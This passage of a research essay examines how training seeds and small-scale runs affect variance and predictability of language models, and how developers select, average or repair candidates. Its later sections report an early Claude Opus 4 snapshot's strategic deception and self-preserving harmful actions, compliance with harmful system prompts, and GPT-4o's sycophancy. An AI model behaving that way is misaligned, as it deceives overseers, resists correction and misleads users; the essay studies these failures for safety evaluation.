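Much of this range probably comes from which behavior was measured. D'Amour and colleagues got both 3% and shares above 40% from the same 100 models, so differences in size or training can't explain that part. A plausible explanation is that every base model learns nearly the same thing about ordinary MNLI pairs from hundreds of thousands of examples, and chance in fine-tuning then decides the borderline ones. On inputs that the fine-tuning data barely cover, the model would then rely more on what it learned in pretraining. HANS fits this explanation poorly, since its examples are very unlike ordinary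 MNLI pairs and yet most of the variance there came from fine-tuning.

Longer fine-tuning doesn't obviously move models further from their parent and from each other, which would raise fine-tuning's share. Chang and colleagues trained twice on 866,138 examples and then on 378,301 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, considerably more than MNLI contains, yet their models with the same parent stayed very close. The content of fine-tuning may matter more than its length.

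Another difference is that their post-training seeds changed only the order of the examples, while seeds for fine-tuning BERT also set the random starting weights of a new final layer. This is unlikely to be the main reason, because Dodge and colleagues got nearly all of their spread in BERT from varying data order alone.

The distinction between an average and a pattern explains why Chang and colleagues found two very different shares, but not why their results differ from those of Zhong and colleagues, who also looked at individual examples. Part of that disagreement may come from how each study scored answers. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, a classifier that gives the right answer a probability of 51% with one seed and 49% with the next counts as having changed its answer completely. Averaging 20 responses and correcting for noise almost eliminates the effect of such small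 shifts. However, Zhong and colleagues repeated their analysis using the probability of the correct answer, and fine-tuning still contributed more variance, so borderline answers can't fully explain the disagreement.

Nobody has repeated both pretraining and a long reinforcement learning stage with different seeds, which would show how much each stage's seeds contribute to the spread among today's assistants. Chang and colleagues stopped before reinforcement learning. Eisenstein and colleagues used it to compare reward models, but did not measure how much of the spread came from its seeds. Because the model learns from answers it samples itself during reinforcement learning, early chance differences could build on one another, and post-training seeds might account for a larger share of the spread than in any of these studies of refusal.

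It is also unclear whether the pretraining run matters less in larger models. Zhong and colleagues found that pretraining's share falls by more than half from the smallest BERT to the largest. For refusals, a new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at a billion, so the effect may shrink slowly with size or hardly at all. None of these studies repeated pretraining above 3 billion weights.

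## Predicting a large model from many small runs

Few developers can afford to repeat pretraining at full scale, but many can repeat it hundreds of times with small models. How much this helps depends on what they want to predict. Write the stress-test score of one large model as

y = μ(recipe, size) + e(run).

The recipe is everything the developer chooses, such as the corpus and the training settings. μ is the average score over all the runs that recipe could produce at a given model size, and e is how far one run's score departs from that average. Small runs can help estimate μ at a larger size, and perhaps how widely e varies. They can't be used to predict e for a particular large run, because e depends on random choices specific to that run.

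Using the same seed at both sizes doesn't help, because the small model's starting weights still have no meaningful relation to the large model's (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*). Even at a fixed size, Chang and colleagues' same-seed reruns failed on noticeably different prompts.

A developer can correctly predict which recipe is better on average and still get a disappointing model from it. Suppose corpus A beats corpus B by 1 point on average, and scores from repeated runs on each corpus have a standard deviation of 2 points, about the largest that Magnusson and colleagues saw in models with a billion weights. If the developer trains one large model on each corpus, the model trained on A will score higher only 64% of the time.

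### Picking a corpus with small models

Magnusson and colleagues built DataDecide to measure how well small runs identify the better recipe. It includes models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion weights, for each of its 25 corpora. For every pair of corpora, the true winner is the one with the higher average over three complete runs at a billion weights. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs for which the small models pick the same winner:

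decision accuracy = (1/|P|) Σ 1[sign(ŷ_A − ŷ_B) = sign(y_A − y_B)].

Here P is the set of all pairs of corpora (300 pairs for 25 corpora), y is the average score at the large size, and ŷ is the prediction of y from small models. Random guessing would score 50%.

The simplest method is to train one small model on each corpus and assume large models would rank the corpora the same way. With 150-million-weight models, which take 2% of the large model's compute, this method picks the better corpus in about 80% of pairs, judged by the average score on ten multiple-choice tests.

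An 80% decision accuracy doesn't mean an 80% chance of finding the best of the 25 corpora. Decision accuracy also weights all mistakes equally, though ranking two corpora in the wrong order does no harm when they differ by a tenth of a point.

Some tests are far more predictable than others. Heineman and colleagues used the same models to compare two ways of scoring the tests, by the share of correct answers and by the probability the model gives to the text of the correct answer. The table shows decision accuracy from 150 million to 1 billion weights.

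| Test | Share of correct answers | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (school science) | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| MMLU (broad exam) | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.3% | 95.7% |
| Minerva MATH (mathematics) | 51.0% | 90.0% |

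Probabilities help most where small models seldom get the answer right, since the probability of the right answer can rise long before the model produces it. On two programming tests, Magnusson and colleagues could predict from small models' probabilities which corpus would give the large model more correct answers. On two mathematics tests, prediction worked only when they scored the large models by probability too. The 90% for Minerva MATH may therefore mean only that small models' probabilities predict the large model's probabilities. A developer who cares about correct answers would have to check separately whether higher probabilities lead to more of them.

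Heineman and colleagues explain much of the difference between tests by a signal-to-noise ratio:

signal-to-noise = [(highest score − lowest score) / average score] ÷ [standard deviation over the last checkpoints / their average].

The signal is the spread in scores among models trained on different corpora, and the noise is the variation in scores over the last few checkpoints of a run. Neither alone predicted decision accuracy well, but their ratio correlated with it at 0.79. Reducing the noise by averaging scores over the last checkpoints raised decision accuracy a little, from 68.9% to 71.3% for a 30-test average. Using only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points over using the full exam.

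### Why fitted curves did no better

A developer could instead train several sizes on each corpus, fit a curve (a scaling law) and extend it to the large size. The standard version in DataDecide has two steps:

L(C) = A / C^α + E

Acc(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b.

The first equation predicts the loss L on a test from the training compute C, and the second converts this loss into accuracy. The other letters are constants fitted to the small runs.

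In principle, a curve fitted across model sizes can show that one corpus starts behind another and later overtakes it, which a ranking at a single size will always miss. Yet none of the eight versions of curve fitting that Magnusson and colleagues tried made better decisions than single-size ranking for the same compute. They infer that such overtaking is fairly uncommon between the small sizes and the target. The measured curves often crossed, but real crossings were hard to distinguish from noise.

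Extrapolation probably also amplifies noise, because a small error in a curve's slope causes a larger error in the prediction the further the curve is extended. The standard version missed the billion-weight scores by 3.1 points on average, even when it was fitted to models of up to 750 million weights. The best version missed by 2.6 points and the worst by 65. An error of 3 points doesn't change the ranking of corpora if it is the same for all of them, but if it varies, it can easily reverse the order of two corpora whose scores are less than 3 points apart.

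Downstream performance also often doesn't follow the expected curve. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data and found a close fit to a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports the more encouraging result that carefully tuned models follow scaling laws even at a few million weights, though it too advises care in extrapolating them.

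### When a jump is really a change in the odds

All these methods predict a typical score, which some behaviors don't have. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The smallest models all failed. From three layers upward, some runs could add the longer numbers, others could not, and few fell in between. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common score stayed low until successes outnumbered failures, then jumped.

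Researchers usually train one model per size, so they would tend to see a new ability appear suddenly. For example, suppose successful runs score 90, failed runs score 10, and the chance of success rises from 10% to 60%.

| Weights | Chance of success | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 10% | 18 | 10 |
| 200 million | 25% | 30 | 10 |
| 400 million | 40% | 42 | 10 |
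| 800 million | 60% | 58 | 90 |

With one run per size, the most likely result is three failures followed by a success, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.75 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 24%. That would suggest the ability needs 800 million weights, even though one in ten runs has it at 100 million. There is a 46% chance of a single clean jump from failure to success, and a 37% chance that the ability appears and then disappears at a larger size. There is also a 16% chance that all four runs fail, in which case the developer might wrongly reject the recipe.

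With many runs per size, the developer would see both groups and could estimate the chance of success. Thirty runs at 100 million weights would include about three successes. The estimate would be rough, since three successes in thirty runs is compatible with a true rate from 2% to 27%, but a single run gives almost no information.

Repeated runs can also show why an average changes. In a second task from the same study, models had to count further than they had in training. As the networks got wider, the average score first fell and then rose. The successful runs kept improving throughout, so the average fell because fewer runs succeeded. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) warns that such U-shaped trends make predictions from small models less reliable. Someone who knows the cause of the dip can at least extrapolate the right quantity, which is the share of runs that succeed.

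The splits remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error, so they don't come merely from marking answers right or wrong. They don't show up in the ordinary loss, however. In the experiment with 80 partly reset copies of Qwen2.5, MMLU scores fell into two groups, but the training losses formed a single smooth peak.

That experiment also shows that a recipe can change a copy's odds of scoring near zero. When exam questions made up 5% of the training data, nearly every 0.5-billion-weight copy scored close to zero because it didn't answer in the required format. At 10% the copies split into two groups, and above 20% they all scored roughly at or above the level of guessing. All the copies with 1.5 billion weights reached that level even at 10%.

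### Larger models can split more

The split closed as models grew there and in the string-continuation task of Baherwani and colleagues, but the opposite happened in another experiment in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. Small transformers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit two rules: move the main auxiliary verb to the front, or move whichever auxiliary comes first. The stress test used sentences where the rules give different results. From "My dog who doesn't bark does sleep", the correct rule gives "Does my dog who doesn't bark sleep?" and the shortcut gives "Doesn't my dog who bark does sleep?"

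Models with three layers all scored around 70%. Most of those with six layers scored 100%, but some scored zero. The six-layer models applied a rule more consistently, but sometimes it was the wrong rule. A developer who had tested only the three-layer models would have expected every six-layer model to be mediocre and seen little reason to train more than one.

### A measurement that carries over

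Many small runs can also help a developer find an early sign of a good run. Yang and Park looked for one among their 278 tiny base models. Pretraining loss had barely helped predict which models would later generalize well, but a linear probe of each model's internal features, run before any fine-tuning, did better. The tenth of models that the probe ranked highest included seven of the 15 that later generalized well.

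If a sign like this, found in small models, also worked in large ones, the developer could pretrain several large models, measure each one, and post-train only the most promising. But the probe missed more than half of the good models even in this simple setting, and nobody has shown that it works in large models.

### When small runs favor the wrong recipe

Small runs can also lead to the wrong choice of recipe, and more seeds won't fix that if every small run has the same bias. Training settings are one source of such bias. DataDecide adjusts the learning rate and batch size to model size but uses the same settings for every corpus. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that this is the wrong comparison, because a developer would tune the large run's settings to the chosen corpus.

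They trained a 125-million-weight model on a web corpus and on a version with more duplicates removed. At one ordinary learning rate the original corpus won, and at a slightly higher one the other did. To see why, consider the improvement from a single training step at learning rate η, which is roughly

gη − hη²/2,

where g measures how well the corpus points the model in the right direction and h reflects the curvature of the loss. Take invented values of g = 3 and h = 4 for corpus A, and g = 2 and h = 1 for corpus B. At η = 0.1, A gains 0.28 and B gains 0.195. At η = 1, A gains 1.0 and B gains 1.5.

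Wang and colleagues therefore suggest training the small models at a tiny learning rate, where g dominates. Across 23 recipes, rankings from small models trained at standard rates had a correlation below 0.75 with rankings from larger, individually tuned models. At tiny rates, the correlation exceeded 0.92 for all three kinds of small model.

This fix works well for ranking corpora by loss, but it may not suit estimating the probability of a behavior. A model trained with steps ten or a hundred times smaller than usual learns much less and might never reach the point where runs diverge. Tuning the small models properly for each recipe is probably safer for such estimates.

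Repeated data cause another bias. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, mixed a small collection of good text with plentiful web text and looked for the best proportions. A trial with a sixteenth of the training tokens also repeats the good text a sixteenth as often, so it makes a large share of that text look harmless. For a model with 1.17 billion weights, such a trial missed the best share of web text by 0.85, on a scale from 0 to 1. The remedy is to shrink the good collection by the same factor. With T training tokens, a share h of good text and n tokens in the collection, the number of repetitions is

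(T/16 × h) / (n/16) = Th/n,

the same as in the full run. This cut the error to 0.10. It isn't a universal cure, since for the smallest model, with 30 million weights, the matched trial did worse than the unmatched one.

The best number of passes through the training data also depends on model size. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, found that 16 passes through a mathematical and scientific corpus worked better than 8 at 50 million weights. At 520 million weights, 8 passes worked better in all twelve paired runs and needed half the training.

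Wang and Kanamori keep a short list instead of predicting a single winner. For each number of passes, they measure how far its loss exceeds that of the best choice at each model size, then fit a line to this gap against the logarithm of model size. They extend the lines to the target size and keep the three options with the lowest predicted gaps. On two further corpora, the list contained the best of seven options at both 200 and 520 million weights. Including the small runs, training only the listed options at the larger size would take about 66% less compute than training all seven there. Keeping the three best options at 80 million weights would have missed the winner on both corpora.

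A gain found in small models may carry over to larger ones even if the explanation for it does not. Yamaguchi and colleagues trained models briefly on sequences of brackets before ordinary pretraining. This raised benchmark scores by an average of 0.8 points at 500 million weights, 1.4 at 1 billion and 1.3 at 3 billion. Researchers working with small models had earlier attributed the gain to a better grasp of grammar, but Yamaguchi and colleagues found no consistent evidence for this. A stress test based on the original explanation might therefore have tested for the wrong thing.

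### Evidence on safety behavior

Most of this evidence concerns loss and benchmark scores. The few comparisons of safety behavior across sizes give mixed results. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) compares five pretraining recipes at two sizes, including one that aims to align the model from the first token. That recipe improved the score on a misalignment test by 18.2 points over ordinary pretraining at 3 billion weights, but by only 2.2 points at 1.7 billion. A developer working at the smaller size would probably have dropped it. Its effects on resistance to jailbreaks and on following written principles appeared at both sizes.

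Among released models, behavior doesn't change in a consistent direction with size either. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests whether agents under pressure to meet a performance target break ethical, legal or safety rules. In 12.5% of cases, the 20-billion-weight version of gpt-oss behaved safely and the 120-billion-weight version did not. With Qwen3.6, the larger model behaved safely and the 27-billion-weight one did not in 16.2% of cases, while the reverse happened in only 1.2%. The models in each pair may differ in training as well as size, and some of the differences in behavior could be due to the seed. Still, nobody could correct for size by assuming that larger models are always safer or always less safe.

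The pretraining run affected refusals at all three sizes that Chang and colleagues tested, so a developer could have learned from small models that repeating pretraining would matter at a billion weights. But they covered only one corpus at the two smaller sizes, so nobody knows the decision accuracy for refusals, meaning how often, of two corpora, the one with fewer failures at 150 million weights would also have fewer at a billion. Finding out would take little compute, since DataDecide already includes small models for all 25 corpora and they need only safety training and testing.

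### How many large runs to buy

Suppose a developer estimates from small runs that a large model from recipe A has a 60% chance of passing the stress test, and one from recipe B a 30% chance. To be at least 95% sure of getting a model that passes, the developer would need four runs of A or nine of B. If the developer trains one model at a time and stops at the first that passes, the average number of runs is 1.7 for A and 3.3 for B. At the earlier estimate of $190 million for a run of 10²⁶ operations, choosing A would save more than $300 million on average. For each recipe, pretraining thirty models with 150 million weights would cost about $800, plus post-training and tests, so even a weak forecast could be worth paying for.

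The forecast would be rough, though. If 18 of 30 small runs passed, the true pass rate at that size could be anywhere from about 41% to 77%, so the same 95% chance of at least one pass could take anywhere from three to six runs. Extending the rate to a model thousands of times larger adds an error that nobody has measured.

The developer can also spread the large runs over several recipes. When two recipes look about equally good, training one model on each samples two seeds, just as training both models on one recipe would, and also protects against a bias in the small runs. Repeating a recipe makes more sense when it has clearly better odds.

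Training one model at a time lets the developer check the forecast after each run. If the chance of success really is 60%, three failures in a row should happen only about 6% of the time. After three failures, the developer could reasonably suspect that the small runs were misleading and try a different recipe before paying for a fourth run.

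## What developers report about choosing among candidates

Some developers of large models build small pools of candidates and publish what they did with them. The most detailed records come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that releases its models with their data and code. *Tulu 3* (2024) covers its post-training of Meta's Llama 3.1, while *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) and *Olmo 3* (2025) cover models it pretrained itself. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) and *Limite 1B* (2026), both from other developers, describe smaller cases.

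The late branches in the table start at or near the end of pretraining and train further on a smaller collection of better text.

| Model | Candidates | What the developer kept | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, 8 billion weights | 5 fine-tuning seeds | best single run | average benchmark score |
| Tülu 3, 70 billion weights | 3 fine-tuning seeds | best single run | average benchmark score |
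| OLMo 2, 7 billion weights | 3 late branches | average of all three | benchmarks |
| OLMo 2, 13 and 32 billion weights | 4 late branches each | average of all four | benchmarks |
| Olmo 3 base model, 32 billion weights | 2 late branches | average of both | benchmarks |
| Olmo 3 Think, first fine-tuning stage | runs at several learning rates | weighted average of two | benchmarks, then informal questions |
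| Limite 1B | 3 late branches | average of all three | a mathematics benchmark |
| German and English model | late checkpoints of one run, and 22 averages of them | one checkpoint | benchmarks |

The pools of separate runs are tiny, and each pool comes from a single pretraining run. Ordinary benchmarks decided nearly every choice.

### Keeping the best run

The five smaller Tülu 3 models had average scores between 59.8 and 60.1, so the seed hardly mattered. The three larger ones scored 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6, which put the best 1.1 points above their mean. Each of these larger runs took about 3,200 chip-hours. For comparison, trying four learning rates in the next training stage, with one of two data mixes, changed the 70-billion-weight model's score by 1.7 points. For the larger models, the seed therefore mattered about as much as the learning rate, which developers routinely tune.

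Ai2 also selected among checkpoints in the final reinforcement learning runs for Tülu 3, evaluating one every 40 to 100 steps and keeping the one that did best on its development benchmarks. For the two middle sizes of OLMo 2, Ai2 used one seed to choose the settings for each post-training stage, then tried up to four seeds with the final settings.

An average over benchmarks can hide a large change in behavior. The 32-billion-weight OLMo 2 averaged 68.8 both before and after its last training stage, reinforcement learning. But its safety score fell from 91.9 to 85.9, which was offset by gains elsewhere, mostly in mathematics and instruction following. Safety is one of ten scores in the average, so a 6-point drop lowers the average by only 0.6. If two seeds differed in this way, a developer who ranked them by this average would see a tie and could easily keep the less safe one.

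By contrast, the safety score of the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 Think, a model that reasons before it answers, rose from 68.8 to 83.6 with further reinforcement learning. Ai2 released one checkpoint after 750 steps, then continued the same run and released another after 2,300. Ai2 presents the later model mainly as better at mathematics, reasoning and following instructions, and says it stopped there because it ran out of compute. Two checkpoints of one run can evidently differ a great deal in safety if a long stretch of reinforcement learning separates them, although the later one is also more capable.

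For the first fine-tuning stage of Olmo 3 Think, the developers put "vibe-test" questions to each of the candidates that had done best on benchmarks. This comes closer to a stress test, since people can notice faults that no benchmark covers, but it is hard to repeat or to compare across candidates. The Paritok-4B developers' choice of checkpoint is a clearer case of selection by stress test.

Ai2 came fairly close to repeating a pretraining run for OLMo 2. It trained two models with different peak learning rates, each on 2 trillion tokens (half as many as the released 7-billion-weight model used) and then on 100 billion tokens of better text. The models scored 73.8 and 73.9 on nine multiple-choice tests, but differed by 2.8 points on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics. With only one model per learning rate, nobody can tell how much of that gap is due to chance. Ai2 used the comparison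 to study the effect of the learning rate, and calls for more research on the gap.

### Averaging the pool into one model

For most of its late branches, Ai2 averaged the candidates instead of choosing one. Developers call the result a soup. With K models, it has the weights

θ_soup = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_K) / K.

*Command A* (2025), a report on a business-oriented language model, notes that a merged model answers faster than an ensemble. Its developers use merging mainly to combine specialist models that separate teams trained, but they also describe averaging runs with different seeds to reduce the effect of the seed.

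A simple model explains why a soup, which averages the weights of several runs, can beat the best of those runs. Suppose the loss rises with the square of the distance from the bottom of a basin, and each run stops at a random point near the bottom. If the runs' errors are independent, they partly cancel when averaged, so the expected excess loss of an average of K runs is 1/K of a single run's. Averaging three runs therefore removes two thirds of the expected excess loss, while picking the best of the three only selects the run that happened to stop closest to the bottom.

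If the models lie in different basins, their average can land on the barrier between them and do much worse than either. Experiments mostly agree with this. *An Empirical Study of Multimodal Model Merging* (2023) merged models for pictures and text, and found that merging worked better after longer shared training. It suggests that shared training makes the weights more likely to start in the same basin. For each of six data mixes, Ai2 took three OLMo 2 branches trained with different data orders, averaged their weights, and compared the result with the best single branch on four measures. The average matched or beat the best branch in 23 of the 24 comparisons, usually by a point or less.

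In the exception, one soup scored 43.0% on 200 grade-school mathematics questions and the best single branch scored 60.5%, a difference of 35 questions. The other two branches may have done much worse than the best one. If so, the soup's score fell between the branches' scores, and averaging would have discarded a good candidate.

Averaging does not always beat the best single model, either. The best averaged Tülu 3 models scored 60.2 at the smaller size and 72.5 at the larger, while the best single runs scored 60.1 and 72.6, so Ai2 kept the single runs. For the German and English model, the developers tested 22 averages of checkpoints and still preferred the checkpoint they had already selected.

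Some variety within a basin helps. For the larger OLMo 2 models, averaging three shorter branches with one trained for three times as long worked better than averaging the three alone. *If You Can't Use Them, Recycle Them* (2024) notes that developers generally discard the vast majority of checkpoints from a frontier model's training. It searched for the best proportions for mixing such checkpoints and found that even those that did relatively badly on some tasks could improve the result.

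*Trajectory Soup* (2026) describes two branches of a 2-billion-weight model that differed only in data order. One was better at general knowledge and the other at mathematics and code, though their overall scores were nearly equal, at 49.49 and 49.55. Two soups made from these branches scored 49.64 and 50.07. In an experiment with a larger model, the best of three branches before fine-tuning was not the best afterwards. The gaps between branches were under half a point, so this may be noise, but it is another reason to test candidates after post-training.

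All these gains are in benchmark scores. A soup combines good and bad candidates, much as an ensemble does, so it is a poor way to fix a fault that only some of them have.

A greedy soup could combine the two approaches. *Checkpoint Merging via Bayesian Optimization in LLM Pretraining* (2024) describes the usual version, which adds a checkpoint to the average only if doing so improves accuracy on held-out data. A developer could use a stress test instead of held-out accuracy. But if only one candidate passes, this amounts to choosing a single model, because there is nothing to average it with.

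### Repairing the recipe

Anthropic's published records describe much more stress testing, but it used the results mainly to change the training. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes tests on several checkpoints, which it calls snapshots. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested an early snapshot of Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. Apollo found more strategic deception than in any other leading model it had studied, and advised against deploying the snapshot even inside Anthropic.

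Anthropic had seen similar behavior in its own tests. It attributes most of the problem to excessive obedience to harmful system prompts, the instructions that a business customer places at the start of a conversation. When asked to help sell sham medical products, early snapshots complied almost every time. While investigating, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset with harmful system prompts. It restored the data and made several other training changes, after which the final model rarely complied.

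Anthropic rejected a candidate after a stress test, in the sense that it kept training and released a later model. It had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model, but its own tests of similar scenarios led it to believe that the model behaved roughly like other deployed models.

Another fault came from pretraining. The corpus included about 150,000 transcripts from an earlier experiment in which Claude had played along with a fictional company's harmful aims. An early snapshot sometimes behaved as if it were still in that story. Anthropic largely removed the problem without a new pretraining run by later training the model on prompts from the experiment, paired with answers based on an older Claude's behavior.

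For a fault with a known cause, repair is clearly the better method. Training with new seeds would not have restored the missing dataset or removed the transcripts from the corpus. But training on prompts from a test makes the test less informative, because the model may learn to handle those prompts and keep the fault elsewhere. Choosing among ten candidates also makes a test less informative, but to a much smaller degree. Anthropic says it can no longer rely on evaluations related to the experiment for Opus 4, because the transcripts were in the model's pretraining data.

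Some faults appeared in every snapshot. In extreme scenarios, Anthropic could get all of them to take harmful actions to preserve themselves. The snapshots presumably came from the same pretraining run, so this doesn't show whether another run would have had the same weakness.

Anthropic also used the snapshots to decide which safeguards the models needed. Some snapshots did better on tests related to weapons, others on hacking or working autonomously, and Anthropic used the highest score any snapshot achieved on each test. When scores are noisy, this method overstates ability, which is safer than understating it when choosing safeguards.

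In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic again describes testing several snapshots. An early version passed a 24-hour alignment review before Anthropic made it widely available inside the company. Anthropic later limited the release to a small group of partners because of the model's hacking ability. That decision did not involve choosing a better-behaved candidate.

### A candidate that passed the wrong tests

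OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a failure of the tests. When updating GPT-4o, the company often tried many small training changes separately, then combined them into one model and evaluated it. The April 2025 update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The resulting model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

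The model had done well on OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and decided to launch it. OpenAI began to restore the previous version three days after the main rollout. It has since promised to treat such behavior as a reason to block a launch, and to add tests for sycophancy.

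Training with more seeds would probably not have prevented this. OpenAI's early assessment is that the changes had looked good individually, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. If so, most runs of the combined recipe would have been too sycophantic. Candidates trained with different recipes would have been more useful. Three changes give eight combinations, including the one with no changes, and testing all eight for sycophancy could have shown which combinations caused the problem.

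Without that test, choosing among several candidates might have made the flattery worse. Users in the trial liked the flattering model, so a developer who picked the candidate with the best user ratings could have picked the most flattering one.

### What the records leave out

These documents are good evidence for what they describe, but they don't reveal much about how common selection is, because developers write mainly about the model they shipped. Even Anthropic's detailed card for Mythos Preview gives results for the final snapshot unless otherwise noted. Companies have little reason to describe rejected candidates, since doing so could reveal their methods or the candidates' embarrassing behavior. When a report mentions only one model, the developer may have trained only that one or chosen it from many candidates.

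Ai2 is also unusual because publishing its methods is part of its purpose. A commercial developer has more compute for extra seeds, but each of its runs also uses far more, so it may do either more or less selection than Ai2.

Unreported selection can also make published scores misleading. If Ai2 had reported only the 72.6 that its best large Tülu 3 model scored, readers would not have known that another seed scored 70.0. Anyone who repeated the recipe once and got the lower score might have thought they had made a mistake.

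To judge a developer's selection, a reader needs to know how many candidates there were, which training stages they shared, which test decided between them, and how the rejected ones scored. Ai2 reports nearly all of this for its Tülu 3 seeds in one small table. Developers already train branches and average them. A similar table of stress-test scores for those branches would show whether they differ in ways that matter, and would require little beyond running the tests.
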